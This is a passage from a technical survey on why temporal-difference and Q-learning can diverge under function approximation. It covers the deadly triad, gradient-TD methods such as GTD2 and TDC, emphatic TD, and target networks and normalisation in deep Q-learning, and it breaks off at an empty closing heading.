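Without function approximation, each state has its own table entry. Let e be the largest error in the table. A target is the correct reward plus γ times an average of next-state estimates, so its expected error is at most γe. Each expected update moves an estimate towards such a target, so the largest error must fall as long as the data cover every state, however often each appears. The argument also covers tabular Q-learning, because the error in the maximum of several estimates is no larger than the largest error among them. If the two states in the one-weight example had separate estimates of 10 and 20, updating only the first would raise it to 18 and then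 stop. The estimates would still be wrong, because no data come from the second state, but they would not diverge.

TD and Q-learning can diverge because states share weights, even when the learner can represent every value exactly. In Baird's example, a learner that completely fitted all seven targets before computing new ones would behave exactly like a table and converge. The actual learner diverges because its small steps towards the targets also change the targets. Complete fitting does not help when the learner cannot represent the targets. In the version of the one-weight example where the second state always leads back to itself, with both states weighted equally and γ = 0.9, each complete least-squares fit multiplies w by 1.08.

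Without bootstrapping, the target doesn't depend on the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the expected TD(1) update is then steepest descent on a weighted squared error, whatever the state shares are. The shares affect which errors matter most, but not whether the method converges. In the one-weight example, the actual return from the first state is always zero, so a step of 0.1 towards it cuts w by 10%.

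Reducing bootstrapping can also be enough to prevent divergence. Suppose again that the second state always repeats, but that the learner updates only from the first. If it uses n rewards before the bootstrapped estimate, its target is 0.9ⁿ × 2w. The target is 1.06w with six rewards, so w grows, but 0.96w with seven, so w shrinks.

Longer returns are harder to estimate from off-policy data, because the learner must multiply the ratios for all the actions along the way. In Baird's example, ten solid actions in a row occur about once in 282 million attempts, and the learner would give that sequence a weight of 282 million. The weighted returns have the correct average, but the learner would need an enormous amount of data to estimate it closely.

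Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's convergence proof applies when the data is on-policy, the estimates are linear, and the policy stays fixed or at least eventually settles.

Giving up any of the three is often hard. A table is impractical for large problems, bootstrapping usually speeds up learning, and off-policy learning lets a program reuse old data or evaluate a policy without following it. Some researchers also cannot choose their data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) reviews methods that economists use to infer people's preferences from records of their decisions, and lists the deadly triad among their limits.

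The triad also remains an obstacle for theory. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) proves fast convergence for a method that learns a policy and its values together, but leaves function approximation for future work because of the triad. The known remedies add another set of estimates, so the analysis would have to track three coupled processes at once. In practice, many deep-learning systems combine all three parts of the triad without diverging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) investigates why, and a later section discusses its results.

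### Divergence with on-policy data

Avoiding the deadly triad by using on-policy data prevents divergence for linear estimates, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear example that diverges even with on-policy data.

The process has three states arranged in a ring. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the next state, with probability ½ each. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero as well. The learner has one parameter θ, which determines all three estimates. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) writes the function in the form

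V_θ = e^(εθ) (a cos kθ + b sin kθ)

with k ≈ 0.866, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's construction, a is a list of three starting estimates that add up to zero. All such lists form a plane, and b is a turned by 90° within it. As θ increases, the estimates follow a spiral in this plane, roughly doubling in size with each full turn.

Averaging over the next states rotates the list of estimates by 60° and halves its length. Discounting then reduces the length to 0.45 times the original. The TD target is therefore closer to zero than the current estimates, and a learner with a table would move towards it and converge.

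A learner with only θ cannot move straight towards the target, because it has to stay on the spiral. Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe its movement as the movement of a table projected onto the direction of the curve. Measured in units of the present length of the list, the target lies 0.775 further in and 0.39 to one side. The spiral runs almost sideways, so it picks up most of the sideways pull and very little of the inward pull. The construction makes θ turn the estimates in the same direction as the averaging does, and in that direction the spiral leads outwards. The expected update is

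g(θ) ≈ 0.087‖V_θ‖²

where ‖V_θ‖² is the sum of the three squared estimates. This is positive for every θ, so there is no fixed point, and both θ and the estimates go to infinity.

The divergence depends on the process moving round the ring in one direction. If it instead moved to each neighbour with probability ¼, the chain would be reversible, and averaging would shrink the estimates without turning them. θ would then fall, and the estimates would spiral in towards zero, as Ollivier's theorem implies.

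Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average behaviour of this learner but did not give a full proof for the noisy algorithm. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way. The example has since become a test case for algorithms designed to converge with nonlinear estimates. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021), for instance, uses it to check the convergence of its methods.

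### An objective does not prevent divergence

Since gradient descent has a reputation for stability, it is tempting to blame these failures on TD's lack of an objective. But a TD update can have an objective and diverge, or have none and converge:

| | The expected update is a gradient | The expected update is not a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Converges | Reversible chain, on-policy | Three-state cycle, on-policy |
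| Diverges | One weight, updated only from the first state | Baird's counterexample |

Earlier sections covered the two on-policy cases. TD reaches the true values in both, although it descends Ollivier's function only on the reversible chain.

In the one-weight example, g(w) = 0.8w, which is the negative gradient of

J(w) = −0.4w²

TD behaves exactly as gradient descent on J should, but J has no minimum, so descending it sends w to infinity. The value error in the first state is w, and J is −0.4 times the square of that error, so lowering J increases the squared error.

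The nonlinear example also belongs in this part of the table because an update with a single parameter always has an objective. In this example, the objective is −1.3 times the mean squared value error, so TD again performs gradient ascent on that error.

Baird's learner has no objective. If its updates followed the gradient of one, ∂g₁/∂w₇ and ∂g₇/∂w₁ would be equal, where gᵢ is the update to wᵢ. Changing w₇ changes the target for the first state, so ∂g₁/∂w₇ is 2 × 0.99/7, or about 0.28. But the update to w₇ depends only on the seventh state's estimate, which does not contain w₁, so ∂g₇/∂w₁ is zero.

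For linear estimates, whether the update has an objective depends on the symmetry of the matrix A, and whether it converges depends on the real parts of A's eigenvalues. An update can therefore diverge despite having an objective, because a symmetric matrix can have negative eigenvalues, or converge without one, because an asymmetric matrix can have eigenvalues with only positive real parts.

An objective rules out divergence under gradient flow if it rises without limit in every direction, as an ordinary squared error does when the features are independent and the data cover every state. For the one-weight learner, whether the objective has this shape depends on the data. With a share d of the updates from the first state, the objective is

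J(w) = (2 − 2.4d)w²

At d = ½ the objective is an upward-opening parabola with its minimum at the true values. It becomes flatter as d rises, is flat at 5/6, and then opens downwards. The learner has an objective throughout, but converges only when d is below 5/6. Baird's learner also switches between convergence and divergence when the seventh state's share of the updates passes 86%, but it has no objective on either side of that threshold, as long as the first six states receive any updates.

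## Can TD learning be turned into true gradient descent?

TD's update does not guarantee progress towards its fixed point, so researchers have instead first chosen a function that has its minimum at that point, then designed an algorithm that descends it. Such algorithms have existed since 2008. They converge on problems where TD diverges, yet most deep reinforcement learning still uses the ordinary TD update.

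### An error that is zero at the TD fixed point

The Bellman residual is unsuitable because its minimum is usually somewhere else. The TD fixed point solves V = ΠTV, so Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009), in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, chose the mean squared projected Bellman error:

PBE(θ) = ‖ΠTV_θ − V_θ‖²_D

The PBE is the squared distance between the current estimates and their projected targets.

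A more useful form follows from the definition of Π. Let C = ΦᵀDΦ, the average of φφᵀ over the data. Then ΠᵀDΠ = DΦC⁻¹ΦᵀD, and since ΦᵀD(TV_θ − V_θ) is the expected TD update g(θ),

PBE(θ) = g(θ)ᵀC⁻¹g(θ)

The PBE therefore measures the size of the expected TD update, weighted by C⁻¹. A year earlier, *A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei, 2008) used the unweighted size, ‖g(θ)‖². Both functions are zero at the TD fixed point.

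### The second set of weights

The 2008 objective is easier to differentiate. Since g(θ) = b − Aθ, half its negative gradient is

Aᵀg(θ) = E[(φ − γφ′)φᵀ] E[δφ]

This gradient is a product of two averages, so estimating both from the same transition gives a biased result, as it does in the residual-gradient algorithm. The remedy is to keep a running estimate of one average and sample the other.

Storing the matrix A would require a number for every pair of features, or about four billion for the 63,303 parameters in one of the experiments below. Sutton and colleagues instead store the vector E[δφ] in a second set of weights, u. The resulting algorithm is GTD, for gradient temporal-difference learning:

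u ← u + β(δφ − u)
θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀu)

The residual-gradient algorithm needs the average TD error in each state, which a learner can estimate only by observing multiple transitions from that state. GTD needs only one average per feature, and every transition contributes to it, so it doesn't need a second sample of the next state.

For the PBE, half the negative gradient is AᵀC⁻¹g(θ), so u has to estimate C⁻¹E[δφ]. Estimating this doesn't require inverting C, because it is the least-squares solution for predicting the TD error from the features. Ordinary regression finds it one sample at a time, which gives GTD2:

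u ← u + β(δ − φᵀu)φ
θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀu)

The other algorithm in the 2009 paper is TDC, or TD with gradient correction. It comes from the same gradient by multiplying out the bracket. Since E[φφᵀ] is C, it cancels C⁻¹ and leaves E[δφ], which is the ordinary TD update. Only the remaining part needs u:

θ ← θ + α[δφ − γφ′(φᵀu)]

For linear estimates, the correction closely resembles −γδφ′, the term that TD leaves out of the gradient of ½δ². TDC restores that term but replaces the actual TD error δ with the predicted error φᵀu. At the TD fixed point, the features no longer predict the error, so u is zero and the correction vanishes.

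In the one-weight example from the previous section, TD increases θ at a rate of 0.8θ when all updates come from the first state. Once u has reached its correct value, which is also 0.8θ, TDC changes θ at a rate of 0.8θ − 1.8 × 0.8θ = −0.64θ, where 1.8 is γφ′, so θ shrinks to zero. But u takes time to reach this value. If θ starts at 10 and u at 0, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, TDC's first update raises θ to 10.8, just as TD's does. The second raises it to about 10.9, and then θ begins to fall.

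### One set of weights descends while the other climbs

GTD2 also has an interpretation as a game. Consider the function

L(θ, u) = 2uᵀg(θ) − uᵀCu

For fixed θ, L is largest at u = C⁻¹g(θ), where it equals PBE(θ). Minimising the PBE therefore means finding the θ that minimises the maximum of L over u. Steepest ascent in u and steepest descent in θ give the two expected updates of GTD2, apart from a factor of 2. Replacing C with the identity matrix gives GTD. *Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) uses this form to show that GTD and GTD2 are true stochastic gradient algorithms for a saddle-point problem. *Accelerated Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Smooth and Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2021) points out that the form also avoids the matrix inverse in the PBE.

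In this game, u is trained to fit any pattern in the TD errors that the features can express, and θ is trained to remove that pattern. The game reaches equilibrium when no such pattern remains.

A saddle-point problem is not an objective in the sense used so far, because one set of weights descends L while the other ascends it. The combined update of θ and u fails the symmetry test. In the one-weight example, raising θ increases the update to u, but raising u decreases the update to θ, so the two cross-derivatives have opposite signs. The combined update fails the test whenever A is not zero, even on a reversible chain, where ordinary TD passes. GTD2 descends the PBE only to the extent that u has reached its optimal value for the current θ.

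### What the proofs guarantee

GTD2 converges even without this descent. Let η = β/α. Under the expected updates,

d/dt (‖θ − θ*‖² + ‖u‖²/η) = −2uᵀCu

The terms containing A cancel, so A does not have to be positive definite, a condition that off-policy data can violate. The sum stops falling only when u is zero, and u stays at zero only if θ has reached the fixed point. Sutton and colleagues (2009) proved convergence with probability one by an eigenvalue argument that uses the same cancellation. The result holds for any policies, any features and any positive η, provided A and C are invertible.

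TDC's guarantee requires α to become negligible compared with β. In the one-weight example, TDC's expected updates converge only if β is more than 0.8 times α. With a smaller β, the correction lags too far behind and θ diverges. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice the behaviour of both algorithms depends on how the two step sizes are tuned relative to each other.

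These early proofs also assume that each transition is an independent sample, whereas a real learner sees one long trajectory. *On Convergence of some Gradient-based Temporal-Differences Algorithms for Off-Policy Learning* (Yu, 2017) proved convergence for off-policy trajectories and for λ above zero, mostly for versions of the algorithms that confine the parameters to a bounded region. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction for linear TDC.

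If A is not invertible, the PBE may have many minima. In the version of the one-weight example where the episode ends after the second state, this happens when exactly 5/6 of the updates come from the first state. The PBE is then zero for every θ, so gradient descent on it never changes θ. *R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026) adds a penalty that makes the solution unique but introduces some bias.

None of these results guarantees that the fixed point is close to the true values. In Scherrer's two-state example, with a reward of 1 in the second state and both states sampled equally often, raising γ to 0.9 makes TD diverge. GTD2 and TDC converge, but to estimates of −5 and −10, while the true values are 9 and 10.

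### Restoring stability by reweighting

Emphatic TD takes a different approach. It keeps TD's semi-gradient but changes how much weight each state's updates receive. The weight f(s) of a state, its emphasis, includes its share of the data and a discounted contribution from the states that lead to it:

f(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ f(s)P(s,s′)

A state whose value serves as a target for heavily weighted states therefore becomes heavily weighted itself. With f in place of d, every row and column of the tabular matrix has a positive sum. The new A is then positive definite for any features, by the argument from the 2015 emphatic TD paper described in an earlier section.

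In Scherrer's example at γ = 0.9, the emphases are 0.5 and 9.5, and A changes from −0.2 to 3.4. Emphatic TD converges to estimates of about 5.6 and 11.2, close to the best representable estimates of 5.8 and 11.6. Reweighting gives a far better answer here than descending the PBE because the two methods have different fixed points.

The emphatic update is still not a gradient. On the three-state cycle with on-policy data and γ = 0.9, the emphasis multiplies every update by ten, so the cross-derivatives change from 0.3 and 0 to 3 and 0 and remain unequal.

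Emphatic TD can have noisy updates. A learner that does not know P estimates the emphasis with a running total, which it multiplies at each step by γ and by the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. In Baird's counterexample this ratio is 7 one time in seven and 0 otherwise, so the mean square of the total grows without bound, almost sevenfold per step. The expected update converges, but a learner using sampled data would be unlikely to follow it closely. Yu describes variants of gradient-TD methods that accept some bias to limit this kind of noise, and had earlier studied similar variants of emphatic TD.

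### Neural networks and local minima

For a nonlinear estimate, the representable value functions form a curved surface instead of a plane, and projecting onto it is impractical. In *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2009) project onto the plane tangent to the surface at the current estimate. The formula for the PBE stays the same, with ∇V(s; θ) in place of φ. Because the tangent plane changes with θ, the gradient has an additional term containing second derivatives of V. A Hessian–vector product computes this term in time proportional to the number of parameters.

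Maei and colleagues prove that nonlinear versions of GTD2 and TDC converge, on-policy or off-policy, if the algorithm keeps θ in a bounded region. They also ran both on the spiral example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, where TD diverges. The estimates converged to the true values, which are all zero, but the proof does not cover this case because θ goes to minus infinity.

In general, the proof guarantees convergence only to a set of local solutions. This set includes the TD fixed points in the region, where the PBE is zero, but it may also include local minima where the PBE is positive. Suppose a learner has one parameter, and the expected TD update is always positive but becomes very small around θ = 3. The PBE can then have a local minimum near 3. Gradient descent would stop there, while TD would slow down but keep increasing θ. Such a minimum does not solve the projected Bellman equation,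 and the value estimates there are not guaranteed to be close to the true values. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that there is no known proof that gradient-TD methods reach a global solution with neural networks.

Later versions replace u with a second neural network that predicts the TD error, like the function h in Kang and Jang's method. This avoids the second derivatives, but Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, 2025) note that the corresponding version of TDC has no convergence proof for nonlinear estimates. Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, 2026) prove convergence for another variant, in which linear TDC updates the last layer while the layers below it change more slowly.

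### Speed compared with ordinary TD

The 2009 paper compared the algorithms on three versions of a five-state random walk, a 14-state chain and 9×9 Go, all with on-policy data. On the small problems, GTD was the slowest, GTD2 was clearly faster, and TDC and TD were the fastest, at about the same speed. The ranking was the same for the PBE and for the error against the true values. In Go, GTD was again the slowest, but the differences between the other three were probably not significant. On Baird's counterexample, the gradient methods converged but TD diverged.

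Maei and colleagues repeated the Go experiment with a nonlinear estimate and measured the error against the actual results of 2,500 games. TDC performed very similarly to TD, and GTD2 performed slightly worse.

Gradient descent on the PBE is likely to be slow because its gradient contains AᵀC⁻¹A, in which A appears twice, whereas TD's speed depends on A. Directions in which TD is slow therefore become even slower. With a table, the PBE is the squared Bellman residual, and gradient descent on it is ten times slower than TD on the three-state cycle, as an earlier section showed.

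TDC probably avoids much of this slowdown because its correction starts at zero and grows only as u learns. Its speed therefore comes partly from not following the gradient closely. Zhu and Murray (2022), in *Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning*, write that slow convergence has kept the stable off-policy methods from being commonly used. They speed up GTD2 by penalising large changes in the value estimates between steps, and report better results than GTD2 and, in several cases, than TD.

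TDRC, a popular variant of TDC, adds a penalty that pulls u towards zero, which brings it closer to TD. Elelimy and colleagues report that earlier studies found it better than TDC on several problems, even with the penalty's strength fixed at 1. But the penalty weakens TDC's guarantee. In the one-weight example, a penalty of strength 1 halves u, and θ grows again, at about a tenth of TD's rate if u adjusts fast enough to track θ.

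### Results in deep reinforcement learning

Elelimy and colleagues tested TDRC with neural networks in 2025. They added it to PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a value network, and ran the resulting algorithm, Gradient PPO, on four simulated robots. Gradient PPO clearly outperformed PPO on two and performed about the same on the other two. However, they had tuned Gradient PPO on these tasks, while PPO ran with its default settings.

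Their other comparison was fairer because they tuned both ordinary Q(λ), a version of Q-learning that spreads credit over several steps, and QRC(λ), its counterpart with gradient corrections. QRC(λ) did better in all five simplified Atari games they tried.

A November 2026 follow-up, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), complicates this result. It introduced an optimiser that gives each parameter a smaller step if it has recently had a large effect on the network's output. With this optimiser, Q(λ) and QRC(λ) performed similarly in the same five games. On each of seven simulated robot tasks, a method with an ordinary TD value network matched or beat its gradient-TD counterpart. Elelimy and White suggest that the optimiser may have closed the gap. If so, part of the advantage found in 2025 came from compensating for poorly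 chosen step sizes and had little to do with having an objective.

### Is the objective worth having?

For linear estimates and on-policy data, TD already converges, so using a true objective mostly just adds a second set of weights and another step size to tune. The case for gradient-TD methods is strongest when the data are off-policy and a diverging estimate would cause serious problems. GTD2 is then the safest choice, though TDC is usually faster if β is large enough. With neural networks, the recent experiments show no clear reason to prefer gradient methods when ordinary TD is stable.

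GTD2 and TDC converge to the same point as TD, and many functions, including the PBE, have their minimum there. GTD and GTD2 descend two of these functions, and any other positive definite weighting of g(θ) gives another. The shared fixed point therefore does not show that TD is a less reliable way of minimising the PBE, or that it minimises any of these functions.

TD can also increase the PBE while converging. Suppose a robot alternates between a depot and one of four customers, chosen at random each time. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving the depot and 2 for leaving a customer, and γ = 0.9. The learner uses a table with all estimates starting at zero. The PBE starts at 2.5, rises to about 2.63 over the first two units of time, and then begins to fall. It rises at first because raising the depot's estimate also raises the targets for all four customers. This chain is reversible, so TD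 does have an objective here, but that objective is Ollivier's function, which falls the whole time.

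## Why does deep Q-learning usually work without an objective?

The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It estimates action values with a neural network and updates them towards bootstrapped targets. It trains on data from a replay buffer, which stores transitions from earlier versions of the policy. DQN therefore combines all three elements of the deadly triad, and its update has no objective, yet its estimates seldom grow without limit.

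### Soft divergence on Atari games

van Hasselt and colleagues investigated this in 2018 on 57 Atari games. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in size. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate passed 100. This is a lenient test, because the values an agent can actually attain are usually much smaller.

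The experiments covered 336 settings, which combined four update rules, three choices of how many rewards to use before bootstrapping, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. Each setting had three runs in every game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

Three of the update rules use a target network, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes every 10,000 frames. Two of them also correct for overestimation, which occurs because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages ½. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one network and estimating its value with the other.

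| Update rule | Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current | current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | copy | current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | copy | copy | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | current | copy | about 10% |

Less bootstrapping also reduced soft divergence, which occurred in 94% of ordinary Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after one reward, but in 21% of those that bootstrapped after ten. Sampling transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. The rate also rose with network size, from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, although larger networks were expected to behave more like tables and be more stable.

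No run produced values too large for the computer to represent. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a weight moves by roughly 0.0001 per update however large the TD error is. The weights can still drift a long way, but they cannot keep growing exponentially as in the one-weight example.

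### Estimates that grow and then recover

In many runs, the estimates quickly rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding a second parameter, u, to the one-weight example. The two states have estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The second state always leads back to itself, and half the updates come from each state.

With γ = 0.9 and u = 0, w grows as before. But u also rises, at a rate proportional to w², which brings the ratio of the two estimates closer to 1. When u passes about 2.35, the expected update to w changes sign. If w starts at 0.1, it rises to about 2.2 and then falls to zero. During this process, the second state's estimate rises from 0.2 to almost 10. A neural network has many such parameters, so growth in one direction can change the features that caused it.

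Runs with soft divergence usually played poorly, but some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000. An error that raises all the action values equally doesn't change their ranking. The setting with the best median score used ordinary Q-learning without a target network, together with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling.

### A sequence of regressions

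In these experiments, the program copied the current weights into the target network every 625 updates. Between copies, the target network does not change, so the targets are fixed functions of the data and the learner is doing ordinary regression, with the frozen-target loss as its objective. Each copy gives the learner a new regression problem.

Each regression can succeed while the sequence fails. For linear estimates, suppose the learner solves each regression completely, and let C = ΦᵀDΦ, as in the previous section. If θ′ is the target network's parameters, then

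θ_new − θ* = (I − C⁻¹A)(θ′ − θ*)

The sequence converges from every starting point only if all eigenvalues of I − C⁻¹A have magnitude less than 1. This condition always holds with on-policy data, because each complete fit multiplies the value error by at most γ.

In the earlier one-weight example where the second state repeats and both states are updated equally often, each complete fit multiplies w by 1.08. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary TD increases w by 2% per update. Copying the weights every 100 updates reduces the growth to 8% per 100 updates, but w still goes to infinity.

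A target network can make a stable learner diverge. Suppose the estimated values of a state and its successor are w and −2w, and all updates come from the first state. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the target is −1.8w, and TD without a target network moves w towards zero. But if the learner fits a frozen target completely before each copy, w is replaced with −1.8w each time, so the estimates alternate in sign and grow. With a step size of 0.1, the learner converges if it copies its weights at least every 11 updates, and diverges if it waits for 12 or more.

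When the sequence converges, the target network leaves the solution unchanged. Lee and He proved this for on-policy linear learning with a target network that moves a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at each step. Both sets of weights converge to the TD fixed point, not to the minimum of the Bellman residual. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about methods for inferring people's preferences, where target networks stabilize learning without changing the solution it converges to.

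### When target networks stabilise learning

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, analysed a learner that takes k steps between copies of its weights to the target network. With k = 1 this is TD, and as k grows it approaches fitting each fixed target completely before the next copy. If the step size shrinks to zero while k stays fixed, the target network makes no difference to convergence, because k very small steps with the same target have almost the same effect as one TD step k times as large.

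A target network can stabilize learning with a constant step size. If fully fitting each target is a contraction and the regressions are stable, then with a large enough number of updates k between target refreshes, the expected distance to the fixed point shrinks geometrically until sampling noise holds it within a fixed bound. The proof allows off-policy data and nonlinear estimates. In Baird's counterexample, nearly complete fits behave like updates to a table. With a step size of 0.01, the learner there diverged for k = 1, 5 and 10, but converged for k of 500 or more.

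Fellows and colleagues also propose a regulariser that vanishes whenever the current weights equal the copied ones and leaves the fixed point unchanged. They conclude that, with suitable tuning, it guarantees convergence for any problem, data or approximator. The one-weight example contradicts this, because the first step after each copy is still a TD step, which moves w away from zero. With only one weight, a regression that converges must end even further from zero in the same direction.

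Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, instead used a penalty that does change the solution. The target network moves much more slowly than the current weights, two projections keep the weights bounded, and a ridge penalty of strength η pulls the current weights towards zero. For linear estimates and off-policy data, the learner converges to the solution of

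(A + ηI)θ = b

provided the features are small enough relative to η. The result extends to Q-learning with a behaviour policy that changes during training, if that policy varies smoothly with the estimates and always keeps visiting every state and action.

The penalty can make the value estimates inaccurate. In Scherrer's two-state example with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in the second state, the true values are 9 and 10, and the penalised solution is θ = 1/(η − 0.2). The estimates are 20 and 40 at η = 0.25, and 5 and 10 at η = 0.4. The theorem's condition on the features requires η above about 2, so the estimates can be at most 0.55 and 1.1.

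In experiments on Baird's counterexample, Zhang and colleagues found that their learners converged even with no penalty (η = 0), while the standard learners diverged despite a mild one. They did not establish when the penalty can be dropped. It can't be dropped in every case, since the one-weight learner diverges without it.

Target networks also have a drawback when learning is already stable, because they delay the spread of new information. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tried copying the learned weights to the target network every 4, 64 and 256 updates, and each interval made Q-learning worse on the problems tested. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, interpret the target network as an implicit regulariser that is hard to adjust. They replaced it with an explicit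 penalty on the learned function and report better performance from less data.

### How generalisation drives divergence

Copying slows the feedback between predictions and targets, but the feedback itself comes from generalisation. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, made this precise by calculating how one small update changes all the action values:

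Q_new ≈ Q + αKD(T*Q − Q)

Here D holds the shares of the data, as before, T*Q is the list of Q-learning targets, and K is called the neural tangent kernel. The entry of K for two state–action pairs x and y is the inner product of their gradients, ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(y), which measures how far an update at one pair moves the estimate at the other. For a table, K is the identity matrix. In the one-weight example, an update that raises the first state's estimate by 1 raises the second's by 2.

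Achiam and colleagues derive a condition under which the update always shrinks the largest error, but they call it extremely restrictive. For γ = 0.99, the combined effect of all other state-action pairs on a pair's estimate, weighted by how often each appears in the data, must be at most about 1/199 of the effect of the pair's own updates. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and on-policy linear TD often converges without meeting it.

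The condition also assumes that the data cover every state-action pair. If an action is missing from the data and updates elsewhere happen to raise its estimate, Q-learning uses the raised estimate in its targets. This raises the estimates at earlier states, and generalisation passes part of the increase back to the missing action. An agent that collects its own data has some protection that a learner with a fixed dataset lacks, because it tends to try actions that it overrates and then learns from the results.

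Achiam and colleagues measured K in untrained networks on data from three simulated robots. Deeper networks and networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, generalised more strongly between pairs. Width increased each pair's response to its own updates but had no clear effect on the relative strength of generalisation. This fits the Atari result that wider networks were not more stable.

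The PreQN algorithm solves a system of equations for each batch to cancel the generalisation within it. With sine activations, it learned stably on five simulated robot tasks without a target network. With ReLU units, it sometimes diverged, and lowering the learning rate fixed this but noticeably reduced performance. PreQN doesn't cancel generalisation to states outside the batch, so it is at best a partial remedy.

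### Normalisation in place of a target network

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) limit generalisation with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and divides the result by their standard deviation. In their version, the resulting feature vector f has length at most 1.

The benefit is easiest to see in the last layer, where the estimate is linear in f. For any direction v in weight space, let a = v · f be the change in the prediction and a′ = v · f′ the change in the next state's estimate. The update pushes the weights further out along v only if the average of

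γaa′ − a²

is positive. For a given a′, this expression is never more than γ²a′²/4, and a′² is at most ‖v‖² because f′ has a length of at most 1. A ridge penalty slightly stronger than γ²/4 therefore outweighs it, whatever the data distribution. Without normalisation, a′ could be arbitrarily large and no single penalty would be enough.

The penalty is still needed when the length of the features is bounded. In Baird's counterexample, all seven feature vectors have length √5, and TD still diverges.

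Gallici and colleagues prove that training the whole network by TD with layer normalisation and a suitable penalty converges if the network is wide enough, the step sizes shrink and the data distribution is fixed. Width matters because the terms with second derivatives fade as the network gets wider. The theorem does not specify the width required, and its penalty can severely distort the values. For example, at γ = 0.99, a state that repeats forever with a reward of 1 per step is worth 100, but with a feature vector of length 1 and a penalty of γ²/4, the last layer would estimate about 4.

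In practice, Gallici and colleagues needed the penalty only for Baird's counterexample. Their algorithm, PQN, has no target network or large replay buffer, and learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel. It matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the computing time, though it needed somewhat more game data.

Layer normalisation clearly improved PQN's scores on a set of ten games. Mixing returns over several steps also mattered, and PQN did best with much less bootstrapping than one-step Q-learning uses. Adding a buffer of a million transitions made training about six times slower but did not change the final performance. PQN's stability therefore does not seem to depend on fresh data.

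### A convergence proof for two-layer networks

Most earlier convergence proofs for neural TD covered networks whose features hardly change during training, or showed only that some estimate reached during training is good. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* proves that the estimates converge for networks whose features do change.

The proof treats an infinitely wide two-layer network as a probability distribution q over neurons. The learner adds noise of strength τ to its updates, and a quadratic penalty of strength λ pulls each neuron's parameters towards zero. Let T(q) be the best regularised fit to the targets that q produces. The network moves towards T(q), but T(q) also moves because the targets depend on q.

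The proof compares the speeds of these two movements. The quantity ρτ measures how fast the network would approach T(q) if the targets stood still, and L_p measures how sensitive the regression is to changes in the targets. If ρτ > L_p, the gap G between the network's regularised frozen-target loss and the lowest loss possible for the same targets satisfies

G(t) ≤ e^(−2(ρτ − L_p)t) G(0)

The map T then brings any two distributions closer together by a factor of at least L_p/(ρτ), so it has a single fixed point, which the network approaches exponentially. Complete fitting with a target network is also stable when it contracts, but here the targets move continuously.

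The fixed point differs from the true value function. If the data are on-policy and the network can represent the true values, its mean squared error is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the relative entropy between a distribution that represents those values and a Gaussian centred on zero. The convergence result extends to off-policy soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation.

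Making λ large enough satisfies the condition. But if both layers use tanh activations, the penalty required by the paper's explicit formula is so strong that, without the added noise, every neuron and therefore the network's output would settle at zero, whatever the rewards are. Weaker penalties may also meet the general condition, but the paper did not estimate ρ or L_p in its experiments on two simplified Atari games.

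### How the evidence stands in 2026

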